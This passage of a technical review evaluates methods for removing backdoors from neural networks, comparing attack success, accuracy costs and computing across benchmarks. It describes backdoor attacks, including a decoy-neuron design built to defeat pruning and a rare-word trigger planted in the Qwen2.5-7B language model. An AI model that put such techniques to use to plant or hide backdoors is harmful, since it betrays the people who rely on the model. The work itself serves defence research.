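| Image warping | 56.41% | 47.87% | 49.01% |
| AdvDoor | 5.85% | 99.22% | 0.02% |
| Narcissus | 0.07% | 83.96% | 0.72% |

AdvDoor uses a single calculated pattern as its trigger to push many images towards the target class, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. Both attacks worked on CIFAR-100 but failed almost completely on the other two datasets. A defence that left 40% attack success on CIFAR-100 would have removed more than half of the BadNets attack's effect but very little of the warping attack's, because the warping attack was much weaker before any defence.

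Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. A difference of a few points between two methods, each run once, could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Larger datasets

Most defences have been tested under fairly easy conditions. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the 183 defences they reviewed were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dates from 2021. About 58% of the defences were tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

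They ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks, three datasets and four network designs. They report the number of defences as both 15 and 16, but list 16. Many of these work during training or screen inputs, so the study covers only some repair methods. It includes NAD and I-BAU, but not fine-pruning or ordinary fine-tuning, and it uses Neural Cleanse only as a detector.

On MNIST, NAD left attack success at roughly 10% to 18% for BadNets, blended and warping triggers, with clean accuracy between about 92% and 99%. The next table covers the larger datasets. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy, averaged over attacks and network designs.

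| Training data poisoned | NAD, CIFAR-100 | I-BAU, CIFAR-100 | NAD, ImageNet | I-BAU, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6%, 68.3% | 0.6%, 39.6% | 50.0%, 0.1% | 0.1%, 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 32.0%, 65.1% | 24.6%, 39.4% | 42.9%, 0.1% | 0.1%, 2.1% |
| 1% | 33.2%, 64.5% | 24.6%, 40.2% | 50.0%, 0.1% | 0.9%, 2.1% |
| 5% | 20.5%, 61.8% | 25.9%, 38.6% | 50.0%, 0.1% | 4.4%, 1.7% |
| 20% | 25.0%, 62.1% | 26.2%, 38.2% | 50.0%, 0.1% | 0.3%, 1.0% |

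NAD was one of the better methods on CIFAR-100, but its results varied widely between attacks. Abad and colleagues report that it lowered attack success to 1% or less for simple triggers added to the image. Average attack success was still 20% to 33%, so other attacks must have kept working in many of the networks. For example, if NAD had lowered the success of three of the four attacks at the 5% poisoning rate to 1%, the fourth would still have to work about 79% of the time to produce the average at that rate.

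NAD seems to do better when more of the data is poisoned, but this may be because the mix of attacks changes. Narcissus poisons only images from the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% poisoning can't include it. It was also one of the hardest attacks to stop. The defences that lowered its success rate most also reduced clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace, which controls the training process, offered a better compromise, with about 22% attack success and 53% clean accuracy.

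On ImageNet, NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is what random guessing gives with 1,000 classes. The 50% attack success also appears in the row with no poisoned data, so it isn't evidence that a backdoor survived. If a ruined network gives every image the same label, its attack success is 100% when that label is the target and 0% otherwise. The average would be 50% if half of the networks gave the target label. The low attack success after I-BAU on ImageNet isn't encouraging either, because accuracy was 2.1% or less.

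Repair can work on ImageNet despite these failures. Veldanda and colleagues removed a backdoor triggered by a red square from an ImageNet network and kept most of its accuracy. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which its developers had often chosen for smaller datasets, and they acknowledge that this probably made some defences look worse than they are. Results with the defaults are still useful, because a defender with an unfamiliar network has little information for choosing better settings.

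Metasift, which picks out clean examples from poisoned training data, was the best defence on ImageNet. It left attack success below 1%, with clean accuracy of about 71%. On CIFAR-100, however, its accuracy never exceeded 12.6%, and attack success reached 68.3% at the highest poisoning rate. Metasift also needs the original training data, which someone who downloads a finished network usually doesn't have.

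The type of network also mattered. Trap and Replace left the attack success rate at about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but about 51% on a vision transformer, both trained on CIFAR-100.

To measure how much a defence's results depend on the dataset, Abad and colleagues calculate a consistency score. For each experiment, they take the attack success rate on each dataset, a_i, and the average over the datasets, ā. The score for the experiment is

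(1/D) · Σ |a_i − ā|

where D is the number of datasets, and the defence's overall score is the average over all experiments. Rates of 1%, 2% and 90% have an average of 31% and a score of about 39. Lower scores mean more consistent results, but not necessarily better ones, since a defence that left attack success at 90% everywhere would score zero. I-BAU and Trap and Replace were among the most consistent defences, but I-BAU had nearly destroyed its ImageNet networks, and Trap and Replace averaged less than 15% accuracy there.

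The results for BaDExpert, Xie and colleagues' detector, also show why it is risky to compare separate papers. In their CIFAR-10 tests, attack success averaged 5.1%. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues measured averages from 66.8% to 98.7%, depending on the poisoning rate. The harder dataset and default settings may partly explain the gap. Xie and colleagues also count rejected inputs as failed attacks, and measuring success only on accepted inputs would give a much higher rate.

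### Where the clean images come from

In nearly all of these tests, the defender has ideal clean data. Iwahana and colleagues state the usual assumption that the clean set comes from the same distribution as the training data. In benchmarks, it's often a random sample of the training set. A company that downloads a traffic-sign network would more likely have to take its own photographs, with a different camera and in different weather.

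Song and colleagues cite a study by Wei and others which found that the source and distribution of the clean data can substantially change how well a repair works. When Pang and colleagues distilled CIFAR-10 networks with traffic-sign images, for example, the warping trigger still mostly worked. But BeDKD still removed backdoors well with sentences from another hate-speech dataset.

The effect of an unrepresentative clean set probably depends on the method. In fine-pruning, if the clean set contains only daytime photographs, neurons that help recognise signs only at night will be inactive, as the backdoor neurons are. Suppose that in a layer of 100 channels, 70 do almost nothing, 8 respond to the trigger and 22 recognise signs, 5 of them only at night. The 5 night channels and the 8 backdoor channels are all inactive on daytime images, so fine-pruning may remove both groups. Testing accuracy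 on the daytime clean set won't detect the loss of night-time recognition.

Fine-tuning could remove backdoors more effectively when the network has not seen the clean images before. Images from its own training set usually produce very small gradients. A network with 93% test accuracy misclassifies about 7% of new images, and these produce much larger gradients. New images from the same distribution might therefore change the weights more than a sample of the training set would. In that case, benchmarks that reuse training images would underestimate how well fine-tuning works. Images from a different distribution would also produce large gradients, but some of the resulting changes would adapt the network to those images and make it worse at its original task.

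Researchers could test this by repairing the same backdoored networks with three clean sets of equal size: training images, new images from the same source, and images from elsewhere. In a related recommendation, Abad and colleagues ask researchers to develop defences that work with similar images from outside the training set.

### Whether low attack success means removal

An attack success rate measures how often a particular trigger works on a network at a particular time, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the backdoor is gone.

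The simplest problem is that an inaccurate network can also have a low attack success rate. In the *TARE* experiments, an early version of ANP left some CIFAR-10 networks with 10% clean accuracy, no better than guessing, yet they counted as successful removals because their attack success was low. The researchers added their 20-point limit on lost accuracy to exclude such networks.

The rate also counts only the final label. Suppose that after a repair, a network gives every stickered stop sign a 51% probability of "stop" and a 49% probability of "speed limit". Attack success is 0% and robust accuracy is 100%, just as they would be if the probability of "speed limit" were close to zero. But the sticker still has a strong effect, and a slight change to the network or the image could bring the attacker's label back. Yan and colleagues found a leftover response of this kind after NAD when they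 put several copies of the BadNets trigger in one image.

A benchmark could easily report the average probability of the target class on triggered images and compare it with the same figure for a network that never had a backdoor. This would reveal some of these cases, although a defender without the trigger can't do it.

A backdoor can also return when the network changes. In one repair by Iwahana and colleagues, pruning almost eliminated a BadNets backdoor, but fine-tuning then restored it. A test straight after pruning would have shown an almost perfect result.

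Min and others, whom Song and colleagues cite on reactivated backdoors, found that networks with low attack success after a repair could quickly recover the backdoor behaviour. They therefore treat resistance to recovery as a separate security requirement. Measuring attack success or robust accuracy once after the repair does not test this resistance.

Backdoor recovery matters in practice because people often keep training a network after repairing it. A company might adapt a repaired traffic-sign network to another country's signs, for instance, and safety tests on the repaired version wouldn't necessarily apply to the adapted one. Benchmarks could measure attack success again after the same further training on clean data for every defence. A low rate after that would be stronger evidence of removal, although it wouldn't rule out recovery under different training.

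The Iwahana result doesn't show how often backdoors recover. On Tiny ImageNet, fine-tuning after pruning weakened the backdoors further. More training can therefore either restore a weakened backdoor or finish removing it, and attack success before that training doesn't predict which.

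## What repair costs in accuracy, robustness and computing

Researchers usually measure the accuracy lost in a repair as clean accuracy before the repair minus clean accuracy after it. If a network's accuracy falls from 93% to 91%, the loss is two percentage points. This figure doesn't show how much of the loss comes from removing the backdoor, because the same procedure might take two points off a network with no backdoor. The figure also depends on how well the attacker trained the network.

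### Repairing a network that has no backdoor

*TARE* runs each repair on a second network with no backdoor to remove. This never-poisoned twin has the same design, training settings and random seed as the backdoored network, but its training images carry no triggers or false labels. The calculation is a simple subtraction, where A is clean accuracy:

reported cost = A(backdoored) − A(backdoored, repaired)

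twin's cost = A(twin) − A(twin, repaired)

extra cost = reported cost − twin's cost

BackdoorBench doesn't allow a poisoning rate of zero, so up to ten of the 50,000 images used to train the twins were poisoned. The researchers used a twin only if the trigger worked on it less than 5% of the time.

The table gives average costs in percentage points for BadNets on CIFAR-10, with 11 backdoored networks and their twins. A negative reported cost means accuracy rose. The Neural Cleanse row covers only the eight networks from which that method removed the backdoor.

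| Method | Reported cost | Twin's cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Fine-tuning barely reduces the twin's accuracy. For twins with no poisoned images, the drop was 0.07 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

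SAU and I-BAU lower the twins' accuracy more than the backdoored networks' because the twins start out more accurate. The twins began at 93.71% and the backdoored networks about two points lower. After I-BAU, the accuracies were nearly equal, at about 88.0% for the twins and 87.8% for the backdoored networks.

The extra accuracy loss therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing the backdoor. To test the effect of lower starting accuracy alone, the researchers trained other networks that had no backdoor but started out less accurate than the twins. Some had wrong labels on 1% or 3% of their training images, and repairs lowered their accuracy by 0.28 and 0.65 points less than the twins'. Others had less training data, and repairs lowered their accuracy by 0.01 and 0.25 points more than the twins'. Only the 0.65-point difference was clearly different from zero. The effect of low starting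 accuracy seems to depend on its cause, so subtracting the twin's loss can't separate that effect from the effect of removing the backdoor. *TARE* gives the twin's loss alongside the reported loss and makes no correction.

The twin's cost matters to a defender who doesn't know whether the network has a backdoor. If the probability of one is p, the expected cost is

p · reported cost + (1 − p) · twin's cost

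At p = 10%, this is 0.51 points for NAD and 2.57 for SAU, even though SAU has the lower reported loss. On these figures, NAD has the smaller loss unless p is above 77%. A defender might still choose SAU because NAD rarely removes a blended trigger.

The damage that Neural Cleanse and ANP do to a network depends on how the defender runs them. Neural Cleanse repairs a network only when its search finds a suspicious class. It wrongly flagged a class in five of the 11 twins, which lost 2.71 points on average from the unnecessary repair. The twin's loss from ANP rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points when the researchers replaced BackdoorBench's pruning cut-off with a rule that a defender could follow.

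A benchmark doesn't need a separate clean twin for every backdoored network, because another clean network trained by the same recipe has similar accuracy after repair. Using that network instead of the twin gives an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. The error is larger for I-BAU and ANP, whose results vary more between runs.

Repair can reduce a clean network's accuracy much more on harder data. On the CIFAR-100 networks that Abad and colleagues left unpoisoned, average clean accuracy was about 68% after NAD and 40% after I-BAU. It was 82.4% with BaDExpert, which doesn't change the network's weights, so this figure roughly indicates accuracy before any repair. Default settings probably explain part of these losses. Most of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed don't discuss how the defence affects a network without a backdoor.

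### When a repair seems to improve accuracy

Some papers report that a repair raises clean accuracy. In BackdoorBench, this often happens with three attacks: image warping, Input-Aware (whose trigger varies with the input) and BPP (whose trigger is a slight reduction in the number of colours). *TARE* attributes the gains to BackdoorBench under-training these networks. The attacks' original code trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs and lowers the learning rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. BackdoorBench keeps this schedule but stops at epoch 100, so the learning rate never falls.

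A repair that trains on clean images can make up for some of this. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the warping twins by 1.99 points, from 91.50%. These twins had no backdoor, so removing one can't explain the gain. The researchers also repaired the twins when they swapped the learning-rate schedules of the warping and BadNets networks. The table shows the change in the twins' accuracy, averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

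| Training recipe | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image warping | +1.84 | −0.78 |
| BadNets | +2.08 | −0.50 |

The direction of the change followed the schedule in 131 of 132 individual results.

Repair does improve the accuracy of an under-trained network. But further training would help that network with or without a backdoor, and a defender shouldn't expect the same gain from a network that the attacker trained properly. After fine-tuning or NAD, the accuracy of a poorly trained CIFAR-10 network seems to depend mainly on the repair's settings. On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, these repairs reduced accuracy differences between networks from as much as 31 points to no more than 3.5.

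Two published claims rest largely on this effect. The paper on a repair called TSBD reported that average accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70% after repair. When *TARE* tested TSBD on warping twins, accuracy rose by 1.11 points in the under-trained ones and fell by 2.59 in the fully trained ones. Another method, CGD, reportedly improved a warping network's accuracy by 3.4 points. It raised the under-trained twins by 2.43 points and lowered the fully trained ones by 0.41. The problem doesn't seem widespread, since these were the only two clear cases among 48 defence papers, although only one person read the papers.

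BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating conceals such gains, because it counts a rise in accuracy as a drop of zero. In symbols, the rating is

DER = ½ · [ max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1 ]

where ΔASR and ΔACC are the drops in attack success and clean accuracy. Suppose a repair lowers attack success by 90 points. It scores 0.95 if accuracy stays the same and 0.935 if accuracy falls by three points. If accuracy rises by three points, the score is 0.95 again. The score therefore gives no hint that the network was under-trained.

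Applied to the leaderboard's accuracies, the formula replaced a negative accuracy loss with zero in 13 of 15 results for under-trained networks and in none of 25 for well-trained ones. This matters most when averaging scores over several attacks or comparing attacks. Repairs tested on the same backdoored network start from the same accuracy, so a low starting accuracy doesn't favour one repair over another.

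### Clean data and the strength of the repair

The size of the clean set can change the cost of repair as much as the choice of method. *TARE* varied this size for ten CIFAR-10 networks without a backdoor, using fine-pruning with 30% of channels removed and fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02. The costs below are for these networks, and the other columns show how often the same repair removed the backdoor from matching networks that had one. One fine-pruning run failed to finish at some sizes.

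| Clean set, as share of training data | Fine-pruning: cost | Backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: cost | Backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Pruning damages the network, and fine-tuning afterwards repairs more of the damage when there is more clean data. The papers that introduced five well-known methods mostly reported accuracy losses of between 0.2 and 3.6 points. Changing only the amount of clean data could produce almost that whole range.

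Fine-tuning with 1% of the data also appears to do little harm, but only because it barely changes the network. With a fixed number of epochs, a smaller clean set means fewer training steps, and at this size fine-tuning removed none of the backdoors.

With heavier pruning, accuracy loss depends more on the amount of retraining data. When the researchers pruned 60% of an ordinary ResNet-18 and retrained it, it lost 27.83 points of accuracy with 1% of the data and 1.10 points with all of it. With 20% pruned, it lost 2.83 and 0.30 points, respectively.

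The loss of accuracy also depends on which layers are pruned. On three BadNets networks, pruning 30% of channels throughout the network lowered accuracy by 7.11 points, while pruning 30% of the last convolutional layer lowered it by 1.49. Both reduced attack success to about 2%. But on networks trained with a different recipe, pruning only the last layer failed to remove the backdoor in all 88 attempts.

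Stronger repairs generally lower accuracy more, and most of that loss appears in the twins as well. On eight BadNets networks, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.05 removed every backdoor and lowered accuracy by 4.28 points, compared with 4.36 in the twins. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 2.08 points (1.99 in the twins) with 30% of channels removed, and by 3.43 points (3.31 in the twins) with 40% removed.

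A test on a language model gave a similar result. *TARE* planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B, triggered by a rare word, and tried 17 fine-tuning settings. The mildest setting that removed the backdoor lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 5.43 points and the twin's score by 5.65. The six milder settings left attack success between 44% and 96%. This was exploratory work on one backdoored model, but it suggests that the retraining itself caused most of the loss.

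An attacker can also make pruning reduce accuracy more. Liu and colleagues designed an attack that places the backdoor in neurons the network needs. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its idle neurons and trains the backdoor into those that remain. The attacker then restores the pruned neurons, with their biases lowered so that they stay idle. These neurons act as decoys, because a defender who prunes the least active neurons first will remove them before the ones that carry the backdoor.

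In the speech network, pruning alone had lowered the original attack's success to 13% and reduced accuracy by about four points. Against the new attack, the same reduction in success lowered accuracy by 55 points. Fine-pruning, which adds fine-tuning to pruning, left attack success at 0% and accuracy at 98.6%. The fine-tuning works because clean images activate the neurons that now carry the backdoor.

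### Losses in single classes

Clean accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. If one of C equally common classes loses δ points of accuracy while the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by δ/C. A 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points with ten classes but by only 0.25 with 100.

Gains in other classes can offset even a large loss in one class. Song and colleagues describe a CIFAR-100 repair by D3 in which overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points although the worst class lost about 25. The other 99 classes must have gained about 97 points in total, or about one point each on average.

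They used each of six methods to repair the same backdoored network three times, with 5% of the training data as the clean set. From each repair they kept the most accurate version with an attack success rate of 10% or less. The table gives the results for BadNets on CIFAR-100, in points.

| Method | Change in overall accuracy | Loss in worst class | Average loss in worst 20 classes | Loss in target class |
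|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.58 | 13.67 | 7.05 | 2.00 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.55 | 16.00 | 6.53 | 3.33 |
| NAD | −8.98 | 30.33 | 21.98 | 4.00 |
| ANP | −1.91 | 52.00 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| I-BAU | −4.60 | 29.00 | 17.25 | 8.00 |
| D3 | −7.72 | 29.67 | 18.22 | 2.33 |

ANP cut accuracy on the target class by 52 points, although overall accuracy fell by less than two. It removes neurons that, when disturbed, shift predictions towards the target class, and some of these probably also help to recognise real members of that class.

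Checking only the target class would miss most of the other large losses. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method that Song and colleagues examined, the target was never the worst-hit class. Different methods also tend to damage different classes. When the researchers compared pairs of methods, typically only 22% of the classes badly damaged by either method were badly damaged by both.

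When I-BAU repaired a traffic-sign network after an Input-Aware attack, overall accuracy rose by 0.69 points, but accuracy on the worst-hit sign fell by 25.19 points. If a sign is rare in the test data, a loss of δ on that sign lowers the average by even less than δ/C.

Some of the smaller losses are probably noise. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by a point, and picking the worst of 100 classes favors those that dropped by chance. Losses of 25 or 52 points are too large to be noise. But it isn't clear how much of the damage the same repair would do to a network that was never poisoned, because there was none for comparison.

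A defender would struggle to detect these losses. A clean set with 5% of CIFAR-100's training images has about 25 images per class, and the repaired network has already trained on those images.

### Adversarial examples and changed conditions

Robust accuracy is measured only on images with the attacker's trigger. It does not cover resistance to adversarial examples or accuracy on shifted data, such as photographs taken at night or with a different camera. A repair could improve one of these three properties and harm another.

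*TARE*, Song and colleagues and Abad and colleagues report accuracy losses on ordinary test images, which don't show how repair affects resistance to adversarial examples or accuracy in other conditions. I-BAU and SAU train against small calculated disturbances, so they might make a network harder to fool with adversarial examples of a similar size. Retraining or pruning with a small clean set might lower accuracy in conditions that the set doesn't cover.

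Researchers could also use a twin here, measuring the accuracy of both it and the backdoored network before and after repair, first on adversarial examples and then on dark or blurred images. If both networks lost about the same amount of accuracy, the repair procedure would be the likely cause. They would need to calculate new adversarial examples for each repaired network, because examples designed for the old weights may fail on the new ones and make the network look more resistant than it is.

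### Computing

Only about 5% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed report how long the defence takes to run. Their own 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. This average leaves out runs that reached the time limit. Three of the defences did not finish within ten hours, and some ImageNet runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory.

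Measured times are scarce, so the methods are compared here by the amount of work they require. A forward pass runs the network once on one image. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates gradients and typically takes about twice as much work, so processing each training image takes as much work as roughly three forward passes. Training a CIFAR-10 network from scratch for 100 epochs therefore takes as much work as about 15 million forward passes. The table gives rough estimates for a defender with 2,500 clean images.

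| Procedure | Forward passes | Share of full training |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations before pruning | 2,500 | 0.02% |
| Fine-tuning for 10 epochs | 75,000 | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning for 100 epochs | 750,000 | 5% |
| Distilling a student for 100 epochs | 1,000,000 | 7% |
| Noise retraining with 30 settings, 10 epochs each | 4,500,000 | 30% |

Distillation takes a third more computation than fine-tuning for the same number of epochs because the teacher also processes every image. The figure for noise retraining is based on one noisy copy of each clean image and 30 combinations of noise level and learning rate, as in NNoculation's traffic-sign search.

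Pruning takes more computing than shown in the first row if the defender measures accuracy after removing each channel. With 512 channels, that could require 1.28 million forward passes. But when only the last convolutional layer changes, the defender can save the output of the earlier layers and rerun only the rest of the network.

Liu and colleagues also found fine-tuning much faster than training from scratch. They fine-tuned AlexNet, an older image network that they used for speech, in less than an hour, while full training can take more than six days. The six-day figure comes from other work that probably used far more data, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

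Neural Cleanse takes a lot of computing when there are many classes, because it searches for a patch for each one. At 300 search steps per class, the setting in *TARE*, ten classes take 3,000 steps and a face network with 1,283 people takes about 385,000.

The computation needed to train CycleGAN is harder to estimate. Its generators produce whole images, and the round-trip loss alone requires four generator passes for each pair of clean and quarantined images. NNoculation trains it on only 700 images, which limits the computation, but the total depends heavily on the image size and the number of epochs. The defender then has to fine-tune both classifiers on the generated images, and repeat the process if a new trigger appears.

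This computing is done only once, whereas NNoculation's second classifier adds a forward pass for every input while the pair is in use. The added passes require more computing than ten epochs of fine-tuning after 75,000 inputs, and more than full training after 15 million. At 30 camera images a second, the networks would reach those totals in about 42 minutes and six days. Running the two networks in parallel avoids most of the added delay but requires more hardware. BaDExpert uses three networks, so it adds two forward passes per input.

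A defender using NNoculation could avoid much of this work. Since the user receives the repaired network's label anyway, the suspicious network doesn't have to run immediately or on every input. Running it on a random tenth of the inputs would cut the extra work by 90%, but the quarantine set would take ten times as long to fill. BaDExpert can't save work this way, because it needs the outputs of all three networks before it can accept an input.
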